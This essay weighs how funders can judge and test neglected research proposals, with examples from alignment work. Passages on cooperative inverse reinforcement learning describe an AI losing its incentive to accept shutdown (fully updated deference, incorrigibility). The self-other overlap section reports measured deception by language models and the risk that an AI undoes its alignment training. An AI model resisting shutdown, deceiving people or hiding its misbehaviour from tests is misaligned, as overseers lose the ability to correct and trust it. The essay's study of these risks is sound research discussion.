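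Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent papers on a topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would take up in the next few months. With the best method, the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one idea matching a later paper in 95 per cent of cases, while the larger GPT-4.1 did so in 76 per cent. The small model's ideas were also broader, which makes them easier to match. The test counts an idea that nobody pursues as a failed forecast even if it is right, so a system trained to do well on it would learn to avoid neglected ideas.

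### Sealed bets

Many organisations publish lists of emerging research topics, but few go back to check them. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, proposes a way to make such lists testable. Before anyone can know the result, the forecaster freezes four things:

- the date, after which the forecaster may use no new information;
- the candidates, meaning every topic that the list could have included;
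- the rule for deciding later whether each choice succeeded;
- the comparison with chance, based on random draws from the same candidates.

The list also has a fixed length, so the forecaster can't keep adding topics until one succeeds. A dated public record holds a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone edited the list. This proves that the list existed by that date, but not that it is good.

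Gracia applied the method to a program that looks for growing topics in medical papers. The program first narrows the field to a set of promising candidates, then chooses its final list from them. It listed 20 topics for each year from 2017 to 2022. A topic counts as a hit if its yearly number of papers at least triples from the year before the list to three years after it, and reaches 100 or more. Of the 120 choices, 85 were hits. Random draws from all topics would have produced 1.8 hits, so the program as a whole did 47 times better than chance. Its final choices were 3.2 times better than random draws from the candidates, which would have produced 26.7 hits.

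Only the second comparison tests the final choice on its own. Narrowing the field raised the odds of a hit by a factor of about 19, and choosing among the candidates raised them by a further factor of 8.5. If anyone could do the first step, for example by leaving out topics that are already shrinking, then a comparison with all topics overstates the forecaster's skill.

The same issue arises in materials science. Gracia cites Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues, who used a model to suggest materials for turning heat into electricity. Within five years, researchers were eight times as likely to have studied one of the top 50 suggestions as a random material, but only three times as likely as a random material with a basic electronic property required for such uses.

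Gracia developed the program over months with the outcomes known, so its 85 hits are not yet evidence that it can predict the future. Six sealed lists will test whether it can, with results due in 2029 and 2030. Sealing prevents anyone from quietly changing a list afterwards, but an interested party still chose the candidates and the rule. The program's design and candidates are secret, and Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that sells the program's lists.

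Gracia acknowledges that growth in the number of papers doesn't mean the science is right. In one of the preprint's tests, on 125 drug molecules, the strength of the early signal was no better than chance at separating molecules that survived development from those that were abandoned. A funder who backed growing topics would find popular research, which is nearly the opposite of neglected research.

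### From published papers to ignored proposals

To compare these judges, it helps to ask how often each would put two items in the right order. A correlation r can be converted approximately, if judgements and outcomes both follow bell curves:

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A correlation of 0 gives 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, and a correlation of 1 gives 100 per cent. The table uses this formula for the rows on predicting citations or output.

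| Judge | What it judged | Outcome | Right order or right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2014 | Accepted papers | Citations | About 52% |
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2014 | Rejected papers | Citations | About 57% |
| US health grant panels | Well-scored, funded grants | Output | About 53% |
| Replication markets | 103 published findings | Replicated or not | 73% |
| Five experts voting | 45 pairs of published methods | Benchmark winner | 49% |
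| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | The same 45 pairs | Benchmark winner | 64% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 1,585 pairs of published methods | Benchmark winner | 77% |
| Li and Jacobson's model | Papers from early 2021 | Citations | A little over 70% |

The percentages are not a fair ranking of the judges, because some judges had harder tasks than others. Grant panels had to separate applications that were all good, while the language models often compared a new method with an older one.

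None of these judges faced a pool like the funder's. Even a judge that kept its accuracy there would help less than you might expect from the percentages. Suppose a judge scores every proposal, and a right proposal outscores a wrong one 77 per cent of the time. If the scores of right and wrong proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that passes 20 per cent of the wrong proposals will pass about 58 per cent of the right ones. The funder would be left with 204 proposals, of which about 6, or just under 3 per cent, would be right, and would have lost 4 right ones. At 64 per cent accuracy, about 4 right proposals would pass and 6 would be lost. Both results are worse than that of the funder's invented screen, which passed 8 right proposals.

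The accuracy would probably fall as well. Wen's pairs came from peer-reviewed papers with clear methods and careful experiments. An ignored forum post may be so vague that two readers would build different things from it. Many alignment proposals have no benchmark at all, and for others a benchmark could measure the wrong thing. For example, on a test that counts visible misbehaviour, a training method that taught a model to hide its bad behaviour might score better than one that reduced that behaviour.

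A model trained on past research may also undervalue the ideas that past researchers overlooked. This problem is worst for models that predict citations, because they are trained directly on what researchers paid attention to. Wen's system was trained on experimental results, which can contradict the consensus, so it could in principle learn that an unfashionable kind of method tends to work. But its training data includes only methods that somebody thought worth testing, so its predictions about areas that everyone ignored are extrapolations. If many funders used the same system, they would all miss the same ideas.

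### What a fair test would need

Organisers could adapt Gracia's four elements to ignored proposals. They would choose a forum and a date, then collect every alignment proposal on the forum that had received no substantive response by that date, including confused proposals. They would remove the authors' names and ask reviewers, traders and models for the probability that each proposal is right. Before seeing any answers, they would write down which experiment or panel will determine whether a proposal is right, and how they will compare the judges' choices with random draws from the same pool.

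Somebody would then have to test the proposals that the judges rejected as well as those they liked, to learn how many right ideas the judges had missed. The ideas that Wen's team borrowed took an average of 103 hours each to carry out, so testing 1,000 of them would take more than 50 working years. AI agents that run experiments could reduce this work, but only for ideas that an experiment can settle.

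Testing only a sample of the rejected proposals costs less but may reveal little. In the funder's example, the screen rejects 794 proposals, of which 2 are right. A random sample of 100 would contain neither about three times in four, and the organisers might then wrongly conclude that the screen rejected no right ones.

Organisers could get round this by adding ideas whose outcomes are known but not public. AI companies have run many safety experiments that they never published, including failures. If the companies shared the original proposals, rewritten to look like forum posts, organisers could quickly measure how often a judge rejects an idea that works. Those ideas would have had at least one supporter inside a company, so they might be easier to recognise than a right idea that has never had one.

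## When an improbable idea is worth testing

Most of the proposals that pass will be wrong, whichever of these judges the funder relies on. But the funder can pay to test a proposal without believing it.

In 1980 doctors generally thought that excess acid, often due to stress, caused stomach ulcers. Two researchers in Australia, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to investigate whether bacteria caused many ulcers. The evidence favoured acid, because treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well and a large 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Marshall and Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria were responsible. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that it was rational for them to start work even while the evidence was against them. They had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and the 1954 study had not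 used the silver stain that makes the bacteria visible, so nobody had ruled out their theory, even though it was still the less likely one.

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge a theory. In the *context of acceptance*, they ask whether the evidence is good enough to believe it, or at least to treat it as true. In the *context of pursuit*, they ask whether it deserves more work. The case for continental drift in the 1920s was weak by the first standard and fairly strong by the second.

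### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Laudan proposed judging an idea by how quickly its supporters had been solving problems with it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that past progress may not continue, and that progress may be slow only because few people are working on the idea. Physicists made little progress on general relativity between about 1925 and 1955, then a great deal after more of them began working on it. Laudan's standard would reject nearly every proposal in the funder's pool, since hardly anyone but the proposers has worked on these ideas.

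Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) look for potential coherence instead. An idea need not fit the evidence yet, but there must be reason to think further work could make it fit, and some plan for dealing with its open problems. They concluded that the bacterial theory of ulcers was already worth pursuing in the 1950s.

Fleisher asks whether work on an idea would advance research even if the idea is false. A testable theory is promising by this standard because a failed test is also informative. So is a theory with a good analogy behind it, because the analogy suggests new predictions, and even a theory with known faults, because the faults show researchers where to look. Some of Fleisher's reasons for working on an idea depend on what other researchers are doing. In 1980 almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory. That was mild evidence against it, but also a reason to work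 on it, since one more researcher could add a lot.

Duerr and Fischer propose that competent judges weigh what an idea might achieve, such as explaining more or connecting separate facts, against the effort of working on it. They doubt that anyone can put a monetary value on such benefits, especially in basic research.

Jamie Shaw has questioned whether there can be even minimal criteria for deciding which ideas to pursue. The challenge comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who pointed out that ideas can recover after looking hopeless for centuries, as atomism and the idea that the Earth moves did. Shaw still thinks criteria can make research more efficient in some settings. A funder with a limited budget is in such a setting, because it will leave most of the 1,000 proposals untested whether or not it has a principle for choosing.

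### What a test is worth

Despite Duerr and Fischer's doubts, a rough calculation in money shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a proposal has a 1 per cent chance of being right and would be worth $5 million if it were. A test costs $20,000 and detects a right idea 80 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.) Then

expected gain = chance of being right × chance of detecting it × value

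= 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000,000 = $40,000

On average, the test gains twice what it costs, so it is worth running even on an idea that is almost certainly wrong. Testing all 1,000 proposals would cost the funder $20 million. The tests would find about 8 of the 10 right ideas, worth $40 million in total, and the rest of the tests would yield nothing.

The same formula gives the lowest chance of being right at which a test pays for itself:

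$20,000 ÷ (0.8 × $5,000,000) = 0.5 per cent

Only 2 of the 794 proposals that the funder's screen rejected are right, so each has about a 0.25 per cent chance of being right, which is too low to justify the test. The 206 that passed include 8 right ones, and testing only those 206 costs about $4.1 million. If the screen and the test make unrelated mistakes, this finds 6.4 right ideas on average, worth $32 million. The funder comes out $28 million ahead, compared with $20 million from testing everything, but misses more right ideas.

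### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that no wrong idea passes the test. If 5 per cent of wrong ideas do, about 50 of them will pass along with the 8 right ones, and a proposal that passes has only a 14 per cent chance of being right. If the funder then spends $500,000 developing each wrong one before finding the mistake, these errors cost nearly $25 million, and the plan to test everything loses about $5 million. Repeating the test on the proposals that passed would cost little more than $1 million. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the plan becomes profitable again, making about $9.6 million.

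The original test returns $2 for every dollar spent, but a funder who can get $3 elsewhere should spend the money there. Often the scarce resource is people who can run the test properly, so the value of the test should also be compared with the value of what they would otherwise do.

The $5 million estimate of the method's value is the most doubtful figure. If the method were worth only $2 million, the expected gain would be $16,000, and the test would not be worth its cost. Nobody can estimate an alignment method's value precisely enough to tell $2 million from $5 million, and the method's author is usually the person most confident in the higher figure.

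### When the prize is enormous

A high enough value would justify testing any idea, however improbable. Suppose an author says that a proposal could prevent human extinction, which the funder values at $1 quadrillion. Even if the proposal has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the expected gain is $800,000, or 40 times the cost of the test. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, after an imagined stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of simulated people unless he is given five dollars.

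One reply is that the author should value a proposal by the difference it would make. That difference depends on what else people are doing to prevent the disaster and on the chance that somebody else would have the same idea. If a correct proposal would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, it is worth $1 billion rather than $1 quadrillion, and the expected gain from testing it falls to 80 cents.

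A fixed budget also limits how much the enormous value of preventing extinction can distort funding choices. If every proposal might help prevent extinction to the same degree, that value doesn't change their ranking. The funder should still start with the proposals that have the best chance of success for the cost of the test. This helps in choosing among safety proposals, but not in deciding how much to spend on safety.

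Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should shrink rough estimates towards what is normal for projects of that kind. Suppose that proposals are typically worth between about -$1 million and $1 million, and that an estimate's likely error is as large as the estimate itself. If the proposals' values and the errors both follow bell curves, a funder should cut an estimate of $1 million to $500,000 and one of $10 million to about $99,000, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. However, assuming a bell curve makes the enormous successes that backers of long shots hope for practically impossible.

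The funder could also ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million. But the limit would be arbitrary, and the answer would depend on how the funder groups the proposals. Ten thousand ideas with one chance in ten million each would fall below it, while a single programme to test them all would have a chance of about one in a thousand. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every general rule for weighing tiny chances will sometimes give up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of a vast one, pass up a vast gain to avoid a minuscule risk, or rank options inconsistently.

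Most funders don't need to solve this problem. It arises only at probabilities far below 1 per cent, and funders can give lower priority to proposals that are worth testing only because their possible benefit is astronomical.

### Why some people should work on unlikely ideas

The calculation treats each test separately, but the value of working on an idea also depends on what other researchers are working on. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models, so each chemist has good reason to choose X-rays. But each extra person adds less than the one before, and if everyone chooses X-rays and the method can't solve the problem, the whole community fails.

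In one version of Kitcher's model,

chance that n people succeed with a method = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, k measures how quickly extra workers help, and e is the constant 2.718. As an example, take 20 chemists, with k at 0.2 and p at 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and assume that at most one method can succeed. If all 20 use X-rays, they have a 59 per cent chance of finding the structure. The best split is 12 on X-rays and 8 on models, which gives them 78.5 per cent.

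Kitcher suggests that ambition may divide chemists between the two methods when a pure love of truth would not. If the discoverer wins a prize, a chemist who switches to the unpopular method has fewer rivals for the prize if that method works. In the example, 15 prize-seekers would end up working on X-rays and 5 on models, with a 76 per cent chance of success. Michael Strevens (2003) used a similar argument to defend the *priority rule*, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule gives people a reason to try approaches that others consider less promising, because they are more likely to be first if those approaches work.

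Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Even ambitious chemists stick with their current method in this case, because switching alone gains them nothing. A laboratory head who can move a whole team may then do better than any number of independent mavericks.

These models assume that scientists know how many others are pursuing each method and how likely each method is to succeed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and found quite different behaviour. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of work. The assumptions are especially doubtful for alignment proposals that other researchers haven't engaged with, where even specialists may not know who is working on what.

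Kevin Zollman used simulations to study how a scientific community can agree too early. His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, using whichever looks better from their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. After a run of bad luck with the better treatment, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer links between scientists took longer to agree but were more often right.

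Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that this advantage appears only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the treatments are hard to tell apart. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also stop them from quickly adopting a successful one.

Zollman's main historical example is in doubt too. The 1954 ulcer study is usually said to have spread quickly and persuaded doctors to give up on the bacterial theory. But in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) found, from medical literature of the previous decade, that researchers had already largely abandoned it. If so, the ulcer case doesn't show that scientists shared their results too freely.

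The modest argument that survives is that when a field has crowded into one approach and extra people add little to it, moving a few of them to an alternative that might still work will probably help. None of the models shows how many should move, and if the best approach still needs everyone working on it, the field may have good reason not to pursue the others.

### Judging thinkers by their best ideas

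*Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies similar reasoning to people. It imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half the hypotheses are false and the other half are as important as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and Alexander guesses that it still would be if only 1 per cent of its hypotheses were true. Alexander compares original thinkers to the box. Isaac Newton spent years looking for codes in the Bible, but physicists could use his law of gravitation without wasting time on the codes. Alexander concludes that one excellent idea should be enough to make a thinker worth reading, however many bad ones come with it.

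Testing a thinker's improbable ideas works when they are cheap to check. If one in 1,000 of the ideas is right, and each test costs $20,000 and detects a right idea 80 per cent of the time, finding a right idea costs $25 million on average. That is worth paying for a cure for cancer, but not for an idea worth $5 million. Alexander partly accepts this, saying that 99 stupid ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth and less willing to spend time on the thinker's other ideas.

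The most prominent comment on the post comes from someone who used to make Alexander's argument and came to regret it. The commenter writes that research communities build on claims that trustworthy members agree on, so they need some way of deciding who is trustworthy. Bad ideas can also take up much more time than the few minutes needed to read them, because a persuasive but unreliable thinker may disrupt other people's thinking for years. Alexander replied that the post was mainly about reading books and should have included more warnings about people one meets in person, where charisma matters more.

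The commenter still thinks an honest thinker with one important new idea deserves a hearing. So an author's earlier mistakes give the funder a weak reason to refuse a cheap test. A record of misrepresenting results is a strong reason, because the funder may have to rely on the author's account of what happened.

### Google's second look at cold fusion

In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced cold fusion. They had passed electricity through palladium in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. They claimed that this produced hundreds of times more heat than chemistry could explain, and attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Within months, after attempts to repeat their result failed, a US government panel advised against further funding.

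Matt Trevithick, a manager at Google, thought that scientists had settled the question of cold fusion too quickly. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, reports that Google had spent $10 million on a new investigation since 2015. Two of the engineers involved had argued that a tenth of energy research money should go to high-risk ideas. About 30 researchers worked out of public view and agreed at the start to publish all their results, including failures.

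Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, found no evidence of the effect. The team had tested three claims:

- *Palladium gives off excess heat once it holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight of its own.* Researchers had usually measured the deuterium through the metal's electrical resistance. The team found errors in this method and used X-rays to see how far the metal had swollen. It passed the threshold only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019).
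- *Some metal powders give off excess heat when heated in hydrogen.* The team built four extremely precise instruments for measuring heat and ran 420 trials. None clearly produced any excess.
- *Pulses of electrically charged deuterium gas around palladium produce tritium, a by-product of fusion.* The team ran similar experiments for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium. It did find fusion happening 100 to 160 times as often as expected, though still very rarely.

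Like silence, a failed test counts more against a claim the more likely the test was to succeed if the claim were true. Suppose a claim starts with one chance in 1,000. If the test would have detected a real effect 80 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about one in 5,000. If it would have detected one only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about one in 1,250. The 420 powder trials are closer to the first case, and the palladium tests are closer to the second because the researchers could hardly ever create the conditions in which the heat was supposed to appear.

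So the team wrote that "continued skepticism of cold fusion is justified" but that ruling it out would take more work, in a passage quoted in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* The physicist Frank Close answered that being unable to rule out an idea is no reason to pursue it. Close is right that this isn't enough by itself, since nobody can completely rule out most wrong ideas. To justify another test, researchers would need a better way of loading the metal, which would raise the chance of detecting an effect.

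The project's main benefits so far have been its by-products. By 2019 it had produced ten peer-reviewed publications and three preprints, including work on how hydrogen enters palladium. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette explains how that work led to a new type of chemical reactor, and then to a bench-top device that fires deuterium into one side of a piece of palladium while an electrochemical cell loads more from the other side. Switching on the cell raised the rate of fusion by 15 per cent. *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (University of British Columbia, 2025) reports that the team counted neutrons, which are direct evidence of fusion, instead of relying on heat as Fleischmann and Pons had.

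This result doesn't support the 1989 claim. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that the device causes fusion by bombarding the metal with fast particles, a method physicists have known since 1934, and produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy it uses. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball does consider the team vindicated in thinking that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion is impossible.

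By-products add to the value of a test whether or not the idea is right:

expected gain = (chance of being right × chance of detecting it × value) + value of by-products

A test's by-products justify its cost only if they are better than what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Google might have learned as much by spending its $10 million directly on hydrogen in metals, rather than on testing cold fusion. But the researchers thought other scientists had avoided research on hydrogen in metals because of its link with cold fusion, which would have left easier discoveries for anyone willing to risk the embarrassment. A funder of alignment research can look for the same advantage by preferring tests that produce something reusable, such as a dataset or a better way of measuring whether a model is deceiving its users.

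### When a proposal could do harm

A failed cold fusion experiment mostly wastes money, but some safety proposals could leave the world worse off if people adopted them. A method that makes models easier to control may also make them more useful, and so speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to make safe. Research into how models work internally can help people build more powerful ones. A method may also backfire directly. For example, training a model on signals from people's brains, which AE Studio has considered, might convey what people want more accurately than their ratings do, or it might teach the model to produce pleasant signals by whatever means work.

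A few harmful proposals can cancel out the gains from the good ones. Suppose that 5 of the funder's 990 wrong proposals would each do $10 million of damage if adopted, and that they pass the test as often as right ones do, because the harm appears only later. About 4 of them pass and do $40 million of damage, which equals the gain from the right proposals. Overall, the funder loses the $20 million it spent on tests. Researchers usually test an alignment method by checking whether it improves a model's measured behaviour, and this is likely to miss harm that appears later.

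An idea can be worth testing even when it is unclear whether it would cause harm. A small experiment on a contained model may be safe even if wide use of the method would not be, and it may reveal the danger before somebody else adopts the method without checking. The funder can also pay for a separate study of how the method might backfire, and agree with the author beforehand on who will see the results. These precautions help less when the idea itself is dangerous, because a careless developer may need only a published description to use it.

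Working on what others have turned down is also riskier when proposals can do harm. If any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call the *unilateralist's curse*. If five funders independently consider a harmful proposal and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a safe one, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. A funder who finds a promising proposal that others have declined should therefore ask them whether they thought the idea was wrong, couldn't afford it, or feared it would do harm if it worked.

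## What has happened to overlooked proposals in alignment research

Alignment research is so young that few of its proposals have had time to prove right or wrong. But we can trace four ideas that people have called dismissed, neglected or ahead of their time. People read all four, which limits what we can learn from them about proposals that nobody answers.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

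In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took up this warning. Because people often misstate what they want, the paper leaves the robot uncertain about it. A person and a robot play a game and earn the same score, based on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

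In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. To the person, a paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.51, a slight preference for paperclips. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would take this as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth only 0.02 less than two paperclips, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. Earlier methods assumed that the robot watches an expert who acts as if alone, but in this game the person does better by choosing items that teach the robot about the preference.

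A follow-up paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot unsure of what a person wants can have a reason to let the person switch it off, since the person's attempt to do so suggests the robot is about to do something unwanted. Critics replied with the problem of *fully updated deference*. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines an AI whose goal is written inside an envelope. The AI makes paperclips, a person tells it that the envelope says something else, and it stops. But once the AI has learned all it can about the contents, it learns nothing new from the person's objections and has no reason to stop.

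*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes simple scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible goals removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey wanted systems that would still shut down as long as one small, verified part worked.

Nearly ten years after the original paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that LessWrong readers had rejected it with almost no thought. He wrote that he had meant it as a language for precisely describing a class of alignment problems and had never claimed that it solved alignment, though for years people came to his lab to persuade him that it didn't.

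Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the site had published more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the idea. He had spent over 50 hours on it and thought it had received more attention than it deserved, including years of work by at least five full-time researchers. He thought the critics were mostly answering Stuart Russell, a much better-known co-author who had publicly promoted the idea as a new basis for building AI. Habryka also searched the site and found no comment by Hadfield-Menell correcting the critics.

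So both men agreed that people had noticed the idea, but they disagreed about whether the critics had understood it. Habryka's count of posts can't settle that. The paper is evidence for Hadfield-Menell's view, because it presents the game as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". But it also derives an approximate algorithm, and a reader who had heard Russell speak could easily have taken the game for a proposed design.

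Lawrence Chan, who had studied in the same research group, thought that LessWrong had engaged with the idea a lot but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. He added that academic reviewers often made the same mistake, as did some members of the group. Rohin Shah, another member, had corrected it in a series of posts on the site, writing that the idea was not a blueprint for a safe AI system. By the end of the exchange, Habryka had talked to another researcher, seen a point he had missed, and conceded that the use Hadfield-Menell intended had received little engagement. Chan estimated that about 25 hours of work applying the framework to proposals LessWrong's readers already cared about could have improved the discussion substantially.

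In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without being told the person's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had largely dismissed these games for complex tasks, because planning with an uncertain goal seemed to need too much computation and the robot needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants. A simulated player working alone took about 200 building actions and finished 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions and the pair finished 80 per cent. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

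This is good evidence that the method can work at a larger scale than its critics expected, though Russell and Anca Dragan worked on both this study and the original paper. The study doesn't address Shah's main reason for working on other things, which is that developers produce today's AI by training large networks, and nobody knows how to make sure a network learns the right kind of uncertainty about people's goals.

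Theorists are still developing the idea. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to achieve about 63 per cent of the best possible performance, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) looks for strategies that a robot can compute while it works, because full planning is still too slow.

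Michael Cohen, who joined the exchange, had a complaint closer to real neglect. He had designed an agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Critics pointed out that nobody could run the agent and that the proof needed unrealistic assumptions, but few people asked whether anyone could overcome these problems. Habryka blamed the paper's density and offered to try to present it more accessibly.

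### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio is a software consultancy that had been working on brain-computer interfaces. In December 2023 it announced that it would look for neglected approaches to alignment and listed ten, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain signals to train AI, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

Its reasoning was that many unlikely ideas can add up to a good chance of success. If each of 100 approaches has a 1 per cent chance of being crucial, and the chances are independent, then

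chance that at least one is crucial = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. If each approach has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works falls to under 10 per cent. Related ideas also tend to fail together. Suppose all 100 approaches need lessons from the human brain to carry over to AI, that there is a 10 per cent chance they do, and that each approach would then have a 10 per cent chance of working. Each approach still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10 per cent, and someone would still have to recognise it.

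AE Studio now also argues that alignment will last only if it makes models more capable. It expects models to keep learning and improving after deployment, and thinks they would lose any alignment that did not help them improve in the process. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, part of an outside survey of alignment research, estimates that the programme has about 15 full-time-equivalent staff.

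*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers about their field. Respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment or that its current work covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluating models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theory.

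Berg and colleagues take this survey result as support for neglected approaches. It supports looking beyond the current approaches, but it can't show that any particular neglected one would work. The respondents were also volunteers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, and the company running the survey had a stake in the answer.

Respondents also misjudged their colleagues. They predicted that other researchers would see alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most didn't. More than 55 per cent wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, but respondents expected less support for this from others. A researcher who wrongly expects colleagues to dislike an idea may never post it, so it wouldn't appear in a citation count or a search for unanswered posts.

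The company's best-known proposal is *self-other overlap*, which it introduced in July 2024. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tested it on language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. The method was inspired by research linking empathy to similar brain activity for oneself and for others. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they concern the model or someone else, then adjust the model so that its internal activity is more alike for the two prompts in each pair. They hope that deceiving others will be harder for a model that represents them much as it represents itself.

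In the main test, a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter. One holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, and the researchers count recommending the room with the cheap object as deception. In a later version of the paper, the training cut deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in Mistral, a small model, and from 100 per cent to under 10 per cent in two larger models. General performance fell little or not at all.

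These are large effects on a narrow test. The training prompts resemble the test, and many people would want an assistant to mislead a burglar. The results also come from the company that invented the method, so a funder should give considerable weight to a replication by another team on different kinds of deception.

One critic thought the whole proposal fails because an AI has to distinguish itself from the people it helps. If someone asks it for a sandwich, it has to understand that the person wants to eat and that it does not. An AI that fully merged self and other might make a sandwich for itself. AE Studio aims to increase the overlap between self and other while preserving performance, but a model that keeps every distinction it needs to be useful may also keep those it needs to deceive. Another commenter warned that an AI able to reflect on its own values might decide to undo the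 training. Someone replied that this would count against every attempt to align an AI that can modify itself. That is true, so the objection gives no reason to prefer other methods.

The first announcement of self-other overlap used the word "neglected", but the idea found readers quickly. Within days, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for rejecting alignment proposals, wrote that it was "not obviously stupid on a very quick skim", and called this unusually positive. The company that presented the idea was established and had staff to run experiments and publicise them. The same idea from an unknown author might have had no response, but this case can't show whether that is true.

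### Sparse dictionary learning

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They had a computer learn a set of basic patterns, called a dictionary, from photographs of nature. It had to rebuild each piece of a photograph from only a few patterns at a time, by keeping the following cost low:

cost = error in the rebuilt image + λ × total strength of the patterns used

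Here λ sets how strongly the computer avoids using many patterns. The patterns it learned looked much like the edges that the brain cells respond to.

The method became useful for alignment research because language models pose a similar puzzle. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the network is doing. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used small models to show how this can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has units. That December Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on separating such concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a dictionary. Two teams published results on language models in autumn 2023. Anthropic's team broke down a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text. The next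 year it found millions of features in a commercial model. Strengthening one of them made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Olshausen and Field's paper was famous in neuroscience, and nobody could have applied it to large language models before such models existed, so it would be wrong to say that everyone overlooked the idea for 27 years. A 2021 paper that Olshausen co-wrote is a better candidate for neglect, since it applied dictionary learning to a language model two years before the method became popular. This fits a wider complaint in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Researchers who study language processing told Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature.

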